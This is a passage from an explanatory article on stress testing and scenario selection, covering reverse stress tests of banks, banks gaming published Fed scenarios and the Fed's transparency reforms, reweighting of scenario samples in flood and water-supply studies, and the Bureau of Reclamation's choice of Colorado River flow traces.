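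The formula also works in reverse. Suppose a bank with the equal split would fail if it lost 20%. Many scenarios would cause that loss, including a 40% fall in the first asset alone, at distance 2, or in the second alone, at distance 4. The most plausible is a 32% fall in the first with an 8% fall in the second, at distance 1.79. A bank holding only the first asset would fail at distance 1, and one holding only the second at distance 2. A supervisor could use these distances to compare banks in a reverse test, provided that everyone used the same Σ.

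Profits on the Austrian loans are not linear, so Breuer and colleagues used an optimiser to find the worst scenarios. For the franc portfolio, the worst scenario at the same distance as the 3% fall in GDP had an expected loss of about €98,000, compared with a €15,950 profit in the recession. GDP hardly moved in this worst scenario. The loss came from a steep fall in the euro and higher interest rates on francs. The worst scenario for the euro portfolio combined lower GDP with higher euro interest rates, and its expected profit fell only to €13,291.

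The result can depend heavily on the distance limit, k. For franc loans to customers with a much lower chance of default, 0.1%, the worst scenario within distance 4 was a stronger euro, and the bank still expected a profit of about €13,900. Raising the limit to 5 allowed a fall in the euro large enough to cause widespread defaults, and the worst case became a loss of about €68,000. A risk manager who chose 4 would have focused on a rise in the euro and missed the losses from a large fall.

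If analysts choose a probability instead of a distance, the worst loss depends on how many factors they include. When the factors follow a normal distribution, an ellipse containing 95% of scenarios has a k of 2.45 with two factors, and the equivalent region with ten factors has a k of 4.28. Adding eight factors that have no effect on the equal split would therefore raise its worst loss from 27% to 48%. Fixing k avoids this, so Breuer and colleagues define plausibility by distance. Traccucci and colleagues see some value in the larger loss, because outside factors may affect a portfolio indirectly.

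The distance is also only as accurate as the estimate of Σ. Assets that are uncorrelated in ordinary years may fall together in a crisis. If the correlation between the two assets were 0.8 instead of zero, the equal split's worst loss at distance 3 would be 43% rather than 34%. Traccucci and colleagues suggest stressing the volatilities and correlations as well.

To avoid a separate search for every bank, a supervisor could spread a modest number of scenarios around the ellipse and use them all. In *Systematic Scenario Selection*, Flood and Korenko propose a grid search of this kind to reduce blind spots.

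### When banks know the test in advance

A bank that knows the scenario can prepare for the test instead of for a recession. Suppose a bank with the equal split learns that the test will be a 60% fall in the first asset and no change in the second. Moving everything into the second asset would reduce its measured loss from 30% to zero, but would reduce its worst loss within distance 3 only from 34% to 30%. If the supervisor bases required capital on the measured loss, the bank might then borrow enough to double its holding of the second asset. Its measured loss would still be zero, but its worst loss would be 60% of the original portfolio.

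This is the same overfitting problem, except that the bank's managers make the choices instead of an optimiser. It may be worse for a banking system than for a reservoir, because a common scenario gives every bank the same reason to buy the second asset. If they all buy it, a fall in its price will hurt them all at once.

Knowing the supervisor's models makes the adjustment easier. If a model treats two kinds of loan as equally risky when one is riskier and pays more interest, a bank can switch to the riskier kind without raising its measured loss. Banks might also copy the supervisor's model, in which case their own tests would no longer be an independent check on it.

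It is harder to establish how much banks do this. Lower measured losses after a scenario is published could mean that banks had gamed the test, or that they had reduced the risks the supervisor was worried about. A better check would be to run their portfolios through a second, unannounced recession as well. If losses fell only in the published one, the banks would mostly have adjusted to the test. The Fed's results for 2025 and 2026 can't show which happened, because the recession changed between the two years and the number of banks rose from 22 to 32.

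The main argument for disclosure is that outsiders can find errors in the Fed's models only if they see the equations, and a single error can affect the capital requirements of many banks at once. Banks also have a reasonable claim to know how the government calculates the requirements they must meet. According to *Fed's Stress-Test Transparency Proposals Seen as 'Step in the Right Direction'* (Hintze, 2026), the biggest banks had long sought more disclosure. They would benefit from it whether they used it to correct errors or to exploit them, so their support is weak evidence of which would happen.

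Keeping a scenario secret does not fully prevent banks from anticipating it, because they can learn a good deal from past tests. For example, unemployment peaked at 10% in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios.

In October 2025 the Fed issued two proposals to open up most of the process. It invited comments on its models, how it designs scenarios, and the draft scenarios for 2026, and proposed to seek comments each year on the scenarios and any material changes to the models (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). The documentation would include the models' equations, variables and assumptions, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, supported the changes but complained that the Board had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

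The Fed adopted the 2026 scenarios in February with few changes. It also kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so it could correct its models in response to comments before using them to set new buffers.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) finalised the wider reforms. The Board voted 6 to 1, Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The Fed will seek comments on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. If a bank's capital ratio falls by 2 percentage points in one test and 4 in the next, the average is 3. Averaging makes capital requirements less volatile when results change because of a new scenario or model, but it also delays the response when a bank has become riskier.

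The Fed released its draft scenarios for 2026 on 24 October 2025, about ten weeks before the start of the quarter in which the simulated recession began. Banks could use that time to rearrange their portfolios. A supervisor could prevent such last-minute changes by testing the portfolios that banks held on a date before the draft came out, but banks could still adjust gradually to published models and to the kinds of recession they had come to expect.

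## How can the two approaches be combined?

Planners can choose a small set of scenarios that differ from one another and in which the policies perform badly. They can also oversample the conditions in which a policy fails, then weight the results to correct its score for the oversampling. Or they can compare all the policies on a common set of scenarios first, then look for each one's failures.

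### Scenarios that are both harmful and different

An analyst who looks only for failures may end up with three versions of the same drought, while one who looks only for variety may include futures that trouble none of the policies. To avoid both problems, Carlsen and colleagues turned the choice into an optimisation in their 2016 study. A computer looks for a small set of scenarios that does well on vulnerability and diversity together. As Eker and Kwakkel describe the method, vulnerability means extreme outcomes that would make possible policies fail, and the diversity of a set is

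D = (1 − w) × smallest distance between any two scenarios + w × average distance over all pairs

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the average counts. The average rewards a wide spread, and the smallest distance penalises near-duplicates. This prevents the problem described earlier, in which maximising the total distance led the utility to pick the same corner of the square twice.

Suppose the water utility has time to discuss three of these five futures and sets w at 0.5. As before, d is drought severity, g is demand growth, A is the reservoir, B the conservation programme and C the desalination plant.

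| Future | d | g | Policies that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | None |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | A and B |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A and C |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | A and B |

If the utility considered only diversity, it would choose futures 1, 2 and 3, which score 0.83, but nothing goes wrong in future 1. If it required only that each future include at least one failure, it could choose any three of the others, including 2, 4 and 5. Those score only 0.27 because 2 and 5 are almost the same, and the desalination plant never fails in them. Using both criteria, the utility chooses 2, 3 and 4. Their diversity score is 0.77, only slightly below 0.83, and each policy fails in at least one of them.

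Carlsen and colleagues also introduced their criteria one at a time to see how each changed the choice. They applied the method to climate-resilient infrastructure in the Volta, Orange and Zambezi river basins in Africa, and concluded that combining the criteria can make scenario selection systematic and transparent. Other people can then repeat the selection and argue about a particular criterion, but the chosen scenarios may not lead to better infrastructure. In Eker and Kwakkel's lake experiment, which used the same diversity measure, carefully selected scenarios did little better than random ones.

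As with baseline selection, the result depends on which policies' failures the utility counts. If it had filtered on the reservoir's failures alone, only futures 2, 3 and 5 would have remained, all of them severe droughts.

Different causes can also lead to the same outcome in different scenarios. *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* (Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte, 2017) describes a version of scenario discovery that looks for several combinations of conditions that produce the same result. In one application, high greenhouse gas emissions occurred with both fast and slow growth in income per person. A planner who represented high emissions with a single fast-growth scenario would miss the slow-growth case.

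Most of the computing goes into running the policies through a large sample of scenarios to find where they fail. Choosing the final set needs no more model runs, but the number of possible sets grows quickly with the size of the set. With five scenarios instead of four, Eker and Kwakkel would have had to check 2.9 billion sets instead of about 73 million. A small set is easy to discuss, but planners have to explain that they chose its scenarios to be hard on the policies.

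### Correcting a lopsided sample

Weights can recover a failure rate from a sample deliberately drawn to include too many failures. Suppose the utility wants to study severe drought closely, so it draws 500 scenarios evenly from the whole square and another 500 only from the part with d above 0.8. About 100 of the first 500 have a severe drought, as do all of the second 500. The reservoir fails in all of these roughly 600 scenarios, so its raw failure rate is about 60%, although it fails in only 20% of the square.

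The correction uses the weight introduced earlier, c(s) = p(s)/h(s), where h is the density the utility sampled from and p is the density it wants results for. Here p is 1 everywhere, because the utility wants results for an even spread. For the mixed sample, h is 3 where d is above 0.8, and 0.5 elsewhere, so the weights are 1/3 and 2 respectively. Multiplying 60% by 1/3 gives the true 20%.

| Policy | Raw failure rate | Weighted failure rate | Even sample with the same accuracy |
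|---|---|---|---|
| A, reservoir | 60% | 20% | 6,000 scenarios |
| B, conservation programme | 30% | 30% | About 510 |
| C, desalination plant | 25% | 25% | About 530 |

The reservoir looks worst on the raw rates but ranks first again once the rates are weighted. The utility also gets about 600 severe droughts to learn from, instead of the 200 in an even sample of the same size.

As the last column shows, the reservoir's failure rate is now as accurate as if the utility had drawn 6,000 evenly drawn scenarios. The rates for the other two policies are only about as accurate as they would be with 500, because fewer runs cover mild droughts and each of those runs counts double. An analyst who wants to compare all three policies should therefore spread the extra runs over the failures of all three.

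The correction works only if h is above zero wherever p is above zero and a policy can fail. If the utility drew all 1,000 scenarios from severe droughts, each would have a weight of 0.2. The reservoir's estimated failure rate would still be 20%, but the conservation programme's would be 6% instead of 30%, because the sample would include none of its failures in milder droughts. Drawing half the scenarios evenly prevents this and keeps every weight at or below 2.

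Under deep uncertainty, the parties may also disagree about p. Let x be someone's probability of a severe drought, with everything else still spread evenly. The weights become x/0.6 for severe droughts and (1 − x)/0.4 for the rest. The reservoir then fails with probability x, while the failure probabilities of the other two options stay at 30% and 25%. Two officials who put the risk of severe drought at 5% and 20% can both support the reservoir, but a third who puts it at 35% will prefer the desalination plant. Reweighting cannot show which of them is right about the risk of drought.

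### Fifteen beliefs about levees on the Po

Ciullo and colleagues used weights to represent many beliefs at once in a study of the lower Po in northern Italy. Levees protect 17 areas along these 115 kilometres of the river, and nobody knows exactly how high the water must rise before a given levee breaks. In January 2014, a levee on the Secchia, a tributary of the Po, failed in a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it. The researchers divided the levees into 52 stretches and sampled each one's breaking level evenly between the top of the levee and 2 metres below the top.

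They ran their model 4,500 times with floods that have a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in any year. Scenario discovery on the existing levees helped them find the stretches whose failure did the most damage. They then designed two measures for seven stretches: raising the levees, or strengthening them so that water could flow over the top without breaking them. A measure passed in an area if it kept flood damage there below a threshold. With the existing levees, damage exceeded that threshold in about a quarter of runs.

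The researchers then reweighted the results for 15 beliefs about the levees. Under the most optimistic belief, a levee breaks on average when the water is 0.6 metres below the top, and under the most pessimistic, when it is 1.3 metres below. The table covers the five areas that flooded with the existing levees.

| Area | Best measure on the even sample (pass rate) | Best measure under the 15 beliefs |
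|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strengthening (100%) | Strengthening under all 15 |
| 2 | Strengthening (81%) | Raising under all 15 |
| 3 | Raising (79%) | Raising under all 15 |
| 4 | Raising (76%) | Raising if levees are weak, doing nothing if they are stronger |
| 5 | Doing nothing (74%) | Raising if levees are weak, doing nothing if they are stronger |

Strengthening levees does badly in some areas because an upstream levee that breaks lets water out of the river and lowers the flood downstream. When the upstream levees hold, that water continues down the river. In the simulations, strengthening caused damage in an area that had previously stayed dry.

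The result for area 2 is the most surprising, since strengthening ranks first on the even sample but not under any of the 15 beliefs. Using an even sample means assuming that a levee is as likely to break with the water 2 metres below the top as with the water almost at the top. None of the 15 beliefs includes that assumption. A planner who treated the even sample as neutral would have chosen strengthening, which nobody holding one of those beliefs would put first.

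Repeating a 4,500-run analysis for each belief would take 67,500 runs, whereas reweighting takes none. But reweighting can make the results less accurate, because a few runs may end up carrying most of the weight. An analyst can check this by calculating the effective number of runs:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If one of these beliefs applies to a single levee, 4,500 weighted runs are as informative as roughly 2,400 ordinary ones. If it applies independently to several levees, their weights multiply, and the 4,500 runs are as informative as about 190 ordinary ones with five levees and about 8 with ten. On the even sample in area 4, raising the levees passes only two percentage points more often than doing nothing. If the weights there cover several levees, a change in the ranking of these two measures could easily be due to chance.

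Fifteen rankings are also harder to explain than one. In areas 4 and 5, though, officials can reduce them to the single question of how weak they think the levees are.

### Comparing first and searching afterwards

Planners can also use the two kinds of scenario in separate steps instead of mixing them in one score. They first compare every policy on the same fixed set. Then they use scenario discovery or direct search to find where each policy fails, and revise the policies to address those failures. Finally, they test the original and revised policies on scenarios they set aside at the start.

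The last stage matters because a revision can fix the failures that prompted it and cause others. Suppose the utility's engineers enlarge the reservoir so that it fails only when d exceeds 0.9. To pay for this, they cancel repairs to the pipes, so the new plan also fails when g exceeds 0.75. Over the whole square, the new plan fails 32.5% of the time, compared with 20% for the original. Testing it only on the scenarios in which the original plan failed would make it look like an improvement, because it fails in only 63% of them. In 300 held-out scenarios spread over the square, the utility would expect about 98 failures from the new plan and 60 from the original.

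Comparing three policies on 1,000 scenarios takes the utility 3,000 runs. Searching for failures with 200 runs per policy adds 600, and testing the three original and three revised policies on 300 held-out scenarios adds 1,800. The total is 5,400 runs, 80% more than the comparison alone. The utility can avoid the 600 search runs by applying scenario discovery to the first 3,000 results, but it may miss small failure regions. The held-out test can miss them too, so a revised policy that could fail disastrously in rare conditions also needs a new search.

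Planners also have to report the two sets of results separately, because adding the search's failures to the first scores would bring back the bias that separating the stages was meant to avoid.

### The Colorado River after 2026

The US government used the first two stages to plan how it will run Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the Colorado River's two main reservoirs, once the existing rules expire at the end of 2026. The draft environmental statement from January 2026 includes the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), which explains how the Bureau, the federal agency that operates the dams, chose 400 scenarios of river flow. Each scenario, or trace, is a sequence of yearly flows up to 2060. The traces came from five collections:

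| Collection | What the flows are based on | Traces available | Traces used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress Test | Records since 1988 | 36 | 36 |
| CMIP5-LOCA | Climate model projections | 64 | 64 |
| Drying with Variability | Past flows, with a drying trend and larger swings added | 100 | 100 |
| Paleo Drought Resampled | A drought from 1576 to 1600, reconstructed from tree rings | 100 | 50 |
| CMIP3 Paleo-Conditioned | Older climate projections, with wet and dry years ordered as in the tree-ring record | 5,600 | 150 |

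The Bureau kept every trace from the first three collections and used an algorithm to fill the gaps with traces from the other two. The algorithm repeatedly adds the trace that differs most from those already chosen. It compares traces on 13 statistics, such as the average flow in the driest ten years, using the same correlation-adjusted distance as the bank researchers in the previous section. None of these statistics involves reservoir levels or water deliveries, so the selection does not depend on policy.

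Average flow ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year across the 400 traces (a million acre-feet is about 1.2 cubic kilometres). Flow averaged 14.6 million acre-feet a year from 1906 to 2024, but only 12.4 million from 2000 to 2024. More than a quarter of the traces have an average below 12.4 million.

Before the last selection, the Bureau removed 996 very wet traces from the largest collection because it considered their high flows dubious. An algorithm that looks for unusual traces would probably have picked many of them. Removing them matters for goals that can fail in wet years, such as avoiding use of the spillway at Glen Canyon Dam, although some very wet traces remain from the other collections.

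The Bureau first measured how often each alternative met its goals across a broad range of flows, then identified the flow conditions in which each was likely to fail. Laura Lamdin, an engineer at Southern California's Metropolitan Water District, explained the two steps with an invented example, reported in Maven's Notebook's *A new lens on the Colorado River*. In the first step, a plan might pass in a trace if Lake Mead stays above an elevation of 1,050 feet more than 80% of the time. In the second, a trace might count as a serious failure if the lake is below 1,000 feet more than 10% of the time. A trace that keeps the lake at 1,020 feet throughout is neither, so readers can't calculate one step's result from the other's.

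The second step needs no more reservoir simulations, because analysts can sort the results they already have. The Bureau includes the Drying with Variability traces in every vulnerability analysis as a reference, to help readers judge how likely the dangerous conditions are. Their median flow drops from 13.4 million acre-feet a year through 2039 to 12.1 million in the 2050s. These traces represent one explicit belief about the future, which readers can accept or reject without changing the 400-trace comparison.

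The results may be harder to explain than to compute. Lamdin warned that a result that occurs in 10% of the traces does not have a 10% chance of happening. Her colleague Shanti Rosset expected every alternative to look less robust than plans did in earlier studies, because the new traces include much wetter and much drier conditions. She thought this could make it harder to reach agreement with the river's upper basin, which tolerates less risk at Lake Powell. An official who compares a new score with an old one may blame the plan for a drop caused by the harder test.

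On 31 July the Bureau of Reclamation published the finished version of the statement, titled *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026). Its preferred alternative is a framework for setting new guidelines, normally every two years, until 2036. According to EIN Presswire's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations*, Lake Powell may release anything from 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year, and shortages in the lower basin may reach 3 million. A framework this broad allows many different policies, and one set of guidelines may fail in a drought where another would work.

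The Department of the Interior adopted the framework on 21 August 2026, along with guidelines for 2027 and 2028 that cut the lower basin's water use by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Nevada's state government and two of its water agencies sued on 24 August, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). One of their complaints is that the department failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives. Better scenarios can't address that complaint, because a stress test can only compare the policies in its candidate pool.

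The Bureau could carry out the third stage every two years, because each new set of guidelines is a revised policy to test on fresh traces. The draft selection left 4,454 traces unused in the largest collection, not counting the very wet ones. These would be a rather easy test, however, because the algorithm took the most unusual traces first, so the rest tend to resemble traces already in the set. A random group set aside before the selection would have been a fairer test.
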